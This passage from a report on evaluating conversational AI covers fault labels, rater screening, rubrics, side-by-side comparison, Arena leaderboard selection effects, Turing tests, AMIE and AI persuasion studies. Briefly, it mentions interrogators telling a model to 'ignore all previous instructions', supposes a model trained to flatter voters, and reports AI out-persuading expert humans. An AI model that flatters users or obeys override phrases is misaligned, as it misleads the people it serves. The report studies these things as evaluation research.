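To compare ABC-Eval with older methods, Finch and colleagues had 46 undergraduates hold 400 conversations of about 30 turns each, on any topic, with four chatbots. Other people then evaluated the conversations using ABC-Eval, 1-to-5 ratings of every reply, 1-to-5 ratings of the whole conversation, and comparisons between pairs of conversations. Raters agreed with each other more on most of the ABC-Eval labels than on the other measures. Together, the labels also best predicted how good the students had found their own conversations. Consistency, relevance, common sense and emotional understanding mattered most, while displays of knowledge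 mattered little.

The labels were also often better at telling chatbots apart. With 32 conversations per chatbot, labeling self-contradictions showed statistically significant differences between the chatbots in five of the six possible pairs, while 1-to-5 ratings of consistency did so in only two. For relevance, though, ordinary ratings worked about as well as labels. The main drawback of labeling is the time it takes, about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with 20 minutes for rating every reply from 1 to 5 and less than 3 for rating the conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues suggest rating whole conversations to measure overall quality and adding fault labels to find particular weaknesses.

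Their four chatbots violated common sense in about 15 to 20% of replies and ignored the user in about 10%. A 30-turn conversation contains 15 chatbot replies. If each has a 15% chance of a fault, independently of the others, 91% of conversations will contain at least one. Even at 5% per reply, more than half will, so a developer can truthfully report that 95% of its model's replies are free of a fault that most users will encounter.

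### Filtering out careless raters

All of these scores depend on raters who pay attention, and many paid online raters don't. A common safeguard is to include a few conversations known to be good and exclude anyone who marks them down, but a rater who gives everything top marks will still pass. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) found a better safeguard in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*.

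Each rater held six live conversations, five with real chatbots and one with a deliberately broken chatbot that gave random replies with some words scrambled. After each conversation, the rater used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much they agreed with each of seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun or that it kept repeating itself. Ji and colleagues threw out all of a rater's work if their scores for the broken chatbot were not significantly lower than for the others.

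The check excluded 76 of 249 raters in the first experiment and 109 of 248 in the repeat. The excluded raters took slightly longer per conversation than those who passed, so screening out fast raters would not have caught them.

Some careful raters are simply harsher than others, so Ji and colleagues also standardised the scores:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is a rater's score, m is the average of all that rater's scores, and s is their standard deviation. An 80 from someone who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 1, and so does a 60 from someone who averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20.

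The two experiments produced almost the same ranking of ten chatbots, with a correlation of 0.969, even though raters chose their own topics. The correlation is high, but the chatbots ranged from fairly good to poor, which makes a ranking easier to reproduce. A rater who notices that a chatbot talks gibberish may still be unable to tell two excellent models apart. A standardised score also depends on which other chatbots the rater saw, so readers cannot compare it with a score from another study. Ji and colleagues had raters score whole conversations, but an evaluator could also use their broken chatbot to screen people who label single replies.

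### When nearly every reply makes sense

Rating whether a reply makes sense no longer helps much in comparing models. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, raters judged whether each reply was a reasonable way to continue a conversation, and the scores barely changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Asking which of two replies was more reasonable did not help either, because raters in a pilot study struggled to rank two replies that both made sense.

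Two other measures did show differences between the models. Raters compared each reply with what a professional writer had written at the same point in the conversation, and scored how well it matched in content and in style. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-5 on both. In one example, the writer had recommended a popular truck and asked whether the customer had driven one. A model instead wrote a numbered list of questions about budget, passengers and fuel, and the rater gave it the lowest mark for both content and style.

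However, matching one writer is not the same as writing a good reply. When the freelance marketplace Upwork, which ran the study, trained a Llama model on other conversations from the same collection, the model's content and style scores rose by about 40%, to around the level of GPT-5. It had probably learned, at least in part, to write like Upwork's writers. The method also works better for conversations that constrain the next reply, because a failure to match the writer means less when the reply could reasonably vary. GPT-4o wrote two replies at each of 100 points in these conversations, and the two had similar content 93% of the time, compared with 74% for open-ended questions.

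Fault labels have remained more useful. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) applied eight labels based on ABC-Eval to about 36,000 conversations, in six languages, between simulated users and eight open-weight models. Weaker models clearly had more faults of most kinds, but the gap was smaller for unsafe, repetitive and false replies. The language model that did the labelling found false replies in 2.7% of even the best model's conversations. The eight models tested were small or medium-sized and dated from 2024, so these rates don't apply to the strongest current models.

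Mendonça and colleagues also had language professionals label 600 of the conversations. The professionals agreed more than 95% of the time on whether a conversation contained false or unsafe replies, but less often on repetition, where the disagreements reflected personal opinion. Agreement this high is easier to reach when a fault is rare. Two raters who each flagged a random 5% of conversations would still agree about 90% of the time.

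Leading models still differed in emotional skill in 2025. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), GPT-4o scored only 2.18 out of 5 for building a connection with the user, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 did consistently well. The newest fault lists are much longer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 50 labels for the model's side of a conversation and 13 for the user's.

### Rubrics written by experts

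Evaluators can also separate good replies from merely reasonable ones with a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance for a reply to a particular message. Evaluators have used rubrics most in medicine, because laypeople often can't tell whether medical advice is good. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubrics in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a reviewer marks whether the reply meets it. For a message about chest pain, a rubric might give ten points for telling the person to call an ambulance and subtract eight for suggesting that they wait until morning. A calm, fluent and specific reply that didn't mention an ambulance would score well on SSA but poorly on this rubric.

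The criteria have to be narrow for this to work. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) requires each one to have a yes-or-no answer, measure exactly one thing, overlap with no other and fit the case. "Accurate and complete" measures two things, because a reply may be one without the other. Even narrow criteria need rules for how to read them. The grading instructions in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) specify that if a criterion lists examples after "such as", the reply need not include them all.

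Experts may still disagree about what belongs in a rubric. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted on every proposed criterion and kept only those that at least two supported. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a language model drafted a rubric from the case and the original doctor's reply, and physicians sent it back with corrections until they had none left. Those rubrics also limit the length of the reply, as the Chinese health platform behind the conversations does for its doctors. Without a limit, a model could score points by mentioning everything.

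Writing a rubric for each case is laborious, and some evaluators prefer general scales. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) has raters score from 1 to 5 how well the clinician, human or machine, drew out information such as the main complaint and the medical history. These scales cover the whole interview and work for any patient, but they leave more to the rater's judgement than rubrics do.

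Rubrics suit conversations in which experts can say beforehand what a reply must include. Experts can do this for questions about chest pain, but much less so for a chat about someone's week, where ten good replies might have nothing in common. They could still write criteria for parts of such a chat, such as acknowledging bad news before changing the subject. But a rubric that demanded more would mostly measure whether the replies matched the rubric author's taste.

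## Comparing conversations side by side

Ji and colleagues dealt with strict and lenient raters by standardising their scores. A simpler way is to ask each rater which of two conversations is better, because a rater is about equally strict with both.

People are also more reliable at comparing two things than at rating one on a scale, as Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. When they collected separate ratings of four chatbots, the scores varied so much from day to day that they had to collect the ratings for all four at the same time. But comparisons don't measure how good a model is in absolute terms, so a model that wins 70% of them may be excellent or may just have an awful rival.

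### Two conversations and one question

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, turned this idea into a procedure for whole conversations:

1. The researchers collect logs of model A talking with people and of model B talking with people, who need not be the same ones.
2. A judge who took no part in either conversation sees one of each, side by side. The models' turns are in colour and the human partners' turns are in grey, because the judge should ignore how well the humans did.
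3. The judge answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", by choosing one of the two speakers. Ties are not allowed. The judge also gives a short reason.
4. The researchers count the wins and work out whether luck could explain the result. Out of 100 comparisons, one model has to win at least 61 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

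Judges who compared single replies would not notice that a model keeps repeating itself. The procedure also needs only conversation logs, so researchers can compare a new model with an old one they cannot run, as Facebook later did with BlenderBot and Meena.

Li and colleagues chose their questions by testing 13 wordings, each with about 20 judges, on handpicked pairs of conversations in which a person was clearly better than a weak, repetitive chatbot. When they told judges to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and asked which was interesting, 86.7% chose the same speaker. When they asked which speaker was more boring to talk to, only 69.6% agreed. With so few judges, chance could produce a gap of this size, so the evidence for any particular wording is weaker than its later popularity suggests. Smith and colleagues reused several of the chosen questions, and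 Doğruöz and Skantze used two of them in their study of BlenderBot.

Li and colleagues made each judge's first comparison a test with a known answer, and they discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong or never gave a reason. They let each judge compare only a few pairs, since one judge who did many comparisons could sway the result. To check the method, they also compared a model with itself, and the votes split close to 50–50.

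In the main experiment, judges compared seven chatbots and human speakers on how engaging they were. The results gave a consistent ranking, with no case of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. People ranked first, but they beat the best chatbot only 53% to 47%. In these short chats, two strangers with invented personalities got to know each other, so the narrow margin may be due as much to the undemanding conversations as to the chatbot.

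Evidence is mixed on whether side-by-side comparison detects smaller differences than ratings do. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, it found significant differences in 8 of 10 pairings, compared with 6 for ratings. In get-to-know-you chats, it found them in only 3 of the 9 pairings that had ratings, compared with 5 for ratings. When the judges instead read conversations that each chatbot had held with itself, it found significant differences in all 9.

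### Which method notices which difference

Smith and colleagues tested the choice of method more directly. They compared the standard 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three relatives:

- the same model without its rule that replies must be at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long
- a much smaller version with 90 million parameters
- a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogue.

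Paid workers held conversations of six messages per side. Some chose between two possible replies at every turn, and the chatbot sent the one they chose. Others talked with a single chatbot, marked each reply as good or not, and finally rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. A further group compared finished conversations using ACUTE-Eval. Smith and colleagues then worked out how often each method would favour the standard BlenderBot. Averaged over questions about preference, humanness and interest, the results were:

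| Difference between the models | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 79% | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| Size of model | 53% | 59% | 55% | 63% |
| Training on dialogue | 90% | 61% | 62% | 71% |

When the models differed in reply length, both kinds of comparison worked far better than ratings, and comparing whole conversations worked very slightly better than choosing between replies. The difference is easy to see when a long reply is next to a short one. When the models differed in size, rating the whole conversation worked best, though every method found the two models close. When they differed in dialogue training, choosing between replies was clearly the most sensitive method. The Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context, and Smith and colleagues think this is more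 obvious during the conversation than when reading it later.

The figures for individual replies are somewhat inflated because Smith and colleagues left out the opening turns and credited each conversation to whichever model won most of the rest. On the preference question about dialogue training, this raised the result from 80% to 93%. Ratings of whole conversations did best on the size comparison, but they also varied most when the researchers split the data into parts.

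A high percentage shows that a method is sensitive only if the standard BlenderBot really was better. That is a safe assumption when the models differ in dialogue training, but less so when they differ in reply length, because longer replies are not always better. People comparing conversations side by side may have noticed a real improvement, or the format may have led them to favour the longer text. The study compared only three pairs of models, which is too few to establish which method is best in general. Developers who expect a specific difference between their models can still use the results to choose a method, but those who don't should use more than one.

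### Ratings from public votes

The number of pairings grows quickly as contestants are added. Li and colleagues needed 28 for eight contestants, and a hundred models would need 4,950. Public arenas avoid having to compare every pair by calculating a rating for each model from whatever comparisons their users make. The best known, now called Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A user types a message, two unnamed models reply, and the user votes for one of them or declares a tie.

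Arena's ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking players by their wins and losses. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arena chooses the ratings under which the votes it received are most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the chess system, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that Arena borrows only Elo's scale. Elo gives recent games more weight because players improve, while Arena assumes that a model stays the same.

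Suppose A wins 75% of its comparisons with B. It wins three times for every loss, so the gap between their ratings has to satisfy

10^(gap/400) = 3

gap = 400 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 400 × 0.477 ≈ 191 points

If B also beats a third model, C, 75% of the time, A is about 382 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. This prediction is reliable only if each model's strength is consistent across opponents. Li and colleagues' chatbots did rank in a consistent order, but a model that excels at code and writes dull stories could beat one rival and lose to another for reasons that a single rating doesn't capture.

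The leading models are much closer together. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 7-point gap means that the leader would win about 51% of the time. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing three votes in every 100,000 could change which model came first in an earlier Arena dataset. They chose the most influential votes, so losing that many at random would rarely change the leader, but a lead of a few points still means very little. Fleisig and colleagues also found that people could deliberately distort such rankings, and they proposed safeguards.

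The ratings are also a limited measure of open-ended dialogue, because users can ask for anything, including code and facts, and may vote after a single reply. A high rating shows that people often prefer a model's answers, but it does not show that they would enjoy an hour's conversation with it.

### Unreleased models under code names

Arena also gives the public a rare chance to talk to unreleased models. A developer can enter a model under an anonymous label, and users who are given it by chance vote on its replies without knowing who made it. Some code names become famous, such as "nano-banana", which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists as the nickname of Google's image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. In 2025 the model attracted so many requests for pictures that Arena had to filter them out of another ranking.

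These votes come from people the developer did not choose, so they are better evidence than a developer's own test. But the developer decides what happens to the result. Under the policy Arena published in March 2024, Arena sent the rating to the developer privately and then removed the model. The developer could also withdraw the model early, or enter several variants and release only one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how developers used this freedom. They combined records of about two million votes with their own samples of Arena comparisons from January to March 2025. In those samples they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories.

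Testing many variants inflates the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each rating misses the true value by some amount because the number of votes is limited, and the standard error measures the typical size of the miss. A developer who picks the highest rating tends to pick a variant that was lucky. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the average excess of the highest rating over the true value is:

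| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors |

The size of this effect in points depends on the number of votes. In September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes. If the ±5 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the best of 27 such ratings would be about 5 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error would be about three times as large and the excess about 15 points. An extra 15 points raises a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to only 52%, which users would hardly notice. But in the November ranking, it would have lifted a model tied for 18th place above the one in seventh.

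Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They disclose in the paper that Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Willison called it "quite a salty paper".

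Arena replied that the margins of error on the identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two scores benefits from this random variation. Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one part of the paper and about 100 points from 10 in another. Arena pointed out that these numbers depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is much closer than the simulation's figures to the roughly 17 points that the table implies for 50 equally good variants.

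Arena also argued that the excess disappears as new votes come in. If a model with a 15-point excess from 3,000 votes receives another 24,000 after the developer chooses it, the excess shrinks to less than 2 points. But this requires the model to stay on the site, so if a developer quotes a private rating for a model it never releases, that rating is still inflated.

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that its policy had been public for more than a year and that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

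### The Llama 4 variant

Choosing among variants that really differ is partly legitimate, and Arena defended it as a way for developers to find their best model. It becomes a problem when the developer releases a different one. In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model. Its announcement, which Willison quoted, advertised the score of a different version from the one people could download, "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

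Meta had labelled the variant experimental, and the rules did not expressly forbid customised models, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged. But few readers of a launch announcement would expect its headline score to come from a model they could not use. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons and added the public version to the site, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Skila AI reported that it ranked 32nd.

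Lucky selection cannot explain a fall from second to 32nd. Voters did prefer the variant, so their votes were good evidence about it but weak evidence about the public model. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

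### Length and style

The comparisons LMArena released also show what voters liked. The variant consistently wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Willison noted that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on Arena. This fits the BlenderBot experiment, in which the wordier model won about 80% of direct comparisons but only about 60% when raters scored the models separately.

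A developer with enough data can train a model to match such tastes. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tests. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that human voters would respond similarly. The experiment still suggests that training on Arena's prompts can improve a model's score without making it better at much else.

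Arena can correct for some biases by adding a term to the rating formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − b·x)/400))

Here x describes an advantage unrelated to quality, such as how much longer A's reply is, and b is the number of points this advantage is worth. Arena estimates b and the ratings together from the votes. For example, if the extra length of A's replies is worth 30 points, A will beat an equally good model 54% of the time, but the correction still gives both models the same rating.

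In May 2026, Arena used this method on votes from a new source. It had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through, which adds some votes on replies that follow earlier conversation. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term for each bias. It also corrects for style in ordinary chat, but in August 2025 it went back to the plain formula for its search ranking because style had different effects there.

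When a reply is longer because it contains something useful, correcting for length removes part of the credit it deserves. The correction also misses anything Arena doesn't measure. A developer could train a model to flatter users, for instance, and no term for length or bullet points would detect it. For a test of conversation, it is safer to publish the average length of each model's replies alongside the win rate, and to repeat the comparison with replies of similar length.

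### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has changed its rules several times since, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out how they stood in autumn 2026:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Arena publishes the score of any public model it has begun to test. Developers can still withdraw unreleased models, and those results stay private. |
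| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants. The rules give no maximum beyond what Arena's system can handle. |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportions | The rules do not require this. |
| Show users the models with the least certain ratings more often | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, and Arena reweights the votes to make up for any imbalance. |
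| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list. |

Arena (formerly LMArena) has done more about scores that are too high because of luck. Earlier in 2025, it marked a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and it removed the mark after 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, it has marked every model that went through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release. The new rule covers far more models, but it has no stated vote threshold.

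The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. Arena lists only models that the public can use. A developer who wants a score listed shortly before release must let people chat with the model on Arena, publicly promise to release it within two weeks, and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already contained these conditions.

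None of this protects readers when a model is never released. Arena sends the rating only to the developer, so a private Arena score in a launch announcement is the developer's own report, even though the public cast the votes. To judge that score, readers would need to know how many variants the developer entered and how many of the votes came in after it picked the winner.

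## Testing what a conversation achieves

Outcome measures record whether a conversation produced an intended result, such as a correct diagnosis, a changed opinion or a donation, whereas SSA labels, side-by-side comparisons and Arena votes record what someone thought of the conversation. Participants don't have to agree on what makes a good conversation, and they may not know what the researchers are measuring.

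A test of what a conversation achieves needs a comparison group, because some people would have given to charity without any conversation, and others would have changed their answer just because someone asked them twice. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to talk with the model, talk with a human partner or have a chat about something else, and compare the results.

### Passing for a person

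Small talk has no obvious outcome, but the Turing test gives it one. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. The interrogator's decision is still a judgement, but it is either right or wrong.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Interrogators had five minutes with both partners on a split screen, and the software delayed the machine's messages to imitate reading and typing. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human over 1,023 games:

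| Machine | All games | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The persona was a set of written instructions to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and usually replies in fewer than five words. Without it, the model was told little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported an earlier test with only one partner at a time, in which GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions. A claim that a model passes is therefore about the model and its instructions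 together, and a reader needs to see both.

Jones and Bergen tried five sets of instructions and seven models before choosing the persona and the two main models. They then ran the actual test on new participants, so a lucky choice would not have inflated the result, as it can when a developer quotes the best of many Arena scores.

The test included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows handwritten rules, to check whether the interrogators were just guessing. If they had been, every machine, even ELIZA, would have scored about 50%. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its score was not significantly below 50%, a standard that is easier to meet with fewer games. Among online workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona passed with 42% over 76 games, but it would have failed with the same score over 250 games. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so its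 pass did not depend on having few games. Llama's pass is less secure because it scored above 50% only among the online workers.

Passing a Turing test shows that people could not tell the model from a stranger in a short text chat, not that the model talked well. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable at conversation. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. When interrogators picked a partner as the human because it didn't know something, they were right unusually often, so a developer could lower a model's score by letting it show what it knows.

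Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone cannot explain how models passed, because in every game the model had to seem more human than a real person. This argument is not entirely convincing, since interrogators most often justified their choice by the partner's writing style, and a typo or a missing full stop can decide even a comparison between two partners.

The test was also narrow, since the typical game had eight messages and interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. Trained interrogators might therefore identify more machines, though people who said they knew a lot about language models did not consistently do better. Jones and Bergen published all the transcripts, so anyone who doubts the result can read the games.

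### AMIE and the patient actors

Medical schools often examine students by having them interview actors who play patients. Google adapted this examination for AMIE, its research system for medical interviews. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describe the procedure:

1. An actor receives a scenario with a known diagnosis. There were 159 scenarios, from Canada, India and the UK.
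2. The actor has two text consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care physicians. The order is random, and nobody tells the actor which is which.
3. AMIE and the physician each submit a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment.
4. The actor rates both conversations. Three specialists, who know the correct diagnosis but not who conducted which consultation, rate the conversations, the diagnoses and the plans.

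AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE significantly better on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. Only the diagnosis is an outcome in the strict sense, because most of the scales record opinions about qualities such as empathy and politeness.

Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it for diagnoses. An automated judge found these about as accurate as the diagnoses from AMIE's own consultations, and both sets were more accurate than the physicians' own. AMIE was therefore about as good as the physicians at getting information from patients, and its diagnoses were better because it interpreted that information better. Any test that judges conversation by an outcome needs a check like this, since the outcome usually depends on other abilities as well.

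The format probably favoured AMIE. Physicians rarely hold live consultations by text, and those in the study had only two practice sessions. AMIE's replies were also longer and more structured, which may have looked like greater care and may have helped raters guess which partner was the machine.

In a later study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), both AMIE and the physicians could use video. Actors rated how well each put them at ease on a scale from 0 to 1. AMIE scored 0.84 on video and 0.76 by text, and physicians scored 0.82 on video. On video, AMIE and the physicians did not differ significantly on this measure, or on politeness, listening or the actors' confidence in their care. The system and the physicians had changed since the first study, but the result suggests that much of AMIE's earlier lead in bedside manner came from making physicians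 type.

Google also tested AMIE over repeat visits. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which Nature published in June 2026, actors playing patients had three text consultations per scenario, about two days apart, with AMIE and with a physician. Google reports that AMIE matched 21 physicians in overall reasoning about treatment, and that its plans were more precise and followed clinical guidelines more closely.

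### AMIE and real patients

When actors play the patients, the diagnosis is written in advance, but for real patients someone has to establish it. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues had three physicians review the patients' records eight weeks after the appointment without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, and its first suggestion was right for 55.

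Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who had treated the patients. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. To hide the source, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had a language model put the plans into a standard format. The raters identified the source correctly 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

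AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against, because the clinic sent its conversation and list of diagnoses to the treating clinicians before the appointment. In 57% of cases, clinicians who had read this material and answered a survey thought AMIE had probably or definitely changed what they did. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so a clinician influenced by AMIE could have helped to make its answer the "correct" one. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients, as one would expect if this had happened, but their illnesses may instead have been easier to recognise.

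The safety result is also weaker than it seems. If 3% of all such chats needed a physician to stop them, 100 chats in a row would still pass without a stop about 5% of the time. In their March 2026 paper, Brodeur and colleagues mention three occasions on which a supervising physician clarified or corrected something. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version that October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians made corrections or additions in up to six chats.

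The Boston study had no comparison group of patients who talked to someone other than AMIE beforehand, so it can't show whether the conversation improved their care. A randomised study could, and Google announced one with the telemedicine company Included Health in February 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026). Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes it as a nationwide test in real online care. In August, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* called the study ongoing.

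Outsiders can check some of this work without using AMIE:

- **The plan.** The Boston team registered its study on ClinicalTrials.gov, so readers can compare what it planned to measure with what it reported.
- **The materials.** Tu and colleagues published their rating scales, a list of the scenarios and two example consultations. Other researchers could put another model through much the same examination.
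- **The review.** Nature published the *Peer Review File* for the study of returning patients, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies.
- **Earlier versions.** Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, had reported 149 scenarios and a lead on 28 of 32 specialist scales and 24 of 26 actor scales. The ten extra scenarios in the Nature version brought in more patients with no worrying new illness, and AMIE's lead did not shrink.

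Outsiders cannot interview AMIE themselves, and it isn't always clear which version they would need. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results come from two systems. Neither model had extra medical training, however, so an outsider with Google's instructions could have built something close to AMIE from a public model.

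### Changing minds and raising money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants first rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI model or a person who argued for the position, or to a control group that talked with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement again afterwards.

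The human persuaders had every reason to try. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, who raise money for charities by talking to strangers, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group:

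| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

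In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. People who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

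A critic can dispute almost any rating of a conversation. The raters may have rewarded fluency, misunderstood the question or had unusual tastes. In *This House Debates AI*, for example, five raters judged each of 100 debates between Llama 3.1 and experienced human debaters. Llama won 51.2% of them, but this shows only what the raters thought of the arguments, not whether the arguments would have changed anyone's mind. A donation is a sum of money that nobody has to interpret. Because conversation partners were assigned at random, a large difference in donations between the groups must come from the conversations and not from the kind of people in each group.

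A change of opinion is easier to dispute than a donation, because participants report it themselves and may change their answer to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness doesn't easily explain the AI's lead, since participants who talked with human persuaders had the same reason to be polite. They also reply that part of the AI's effect remained when they contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, though it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

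Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person, but many must have guessed, because the AI wrote about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, participants found it more human, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

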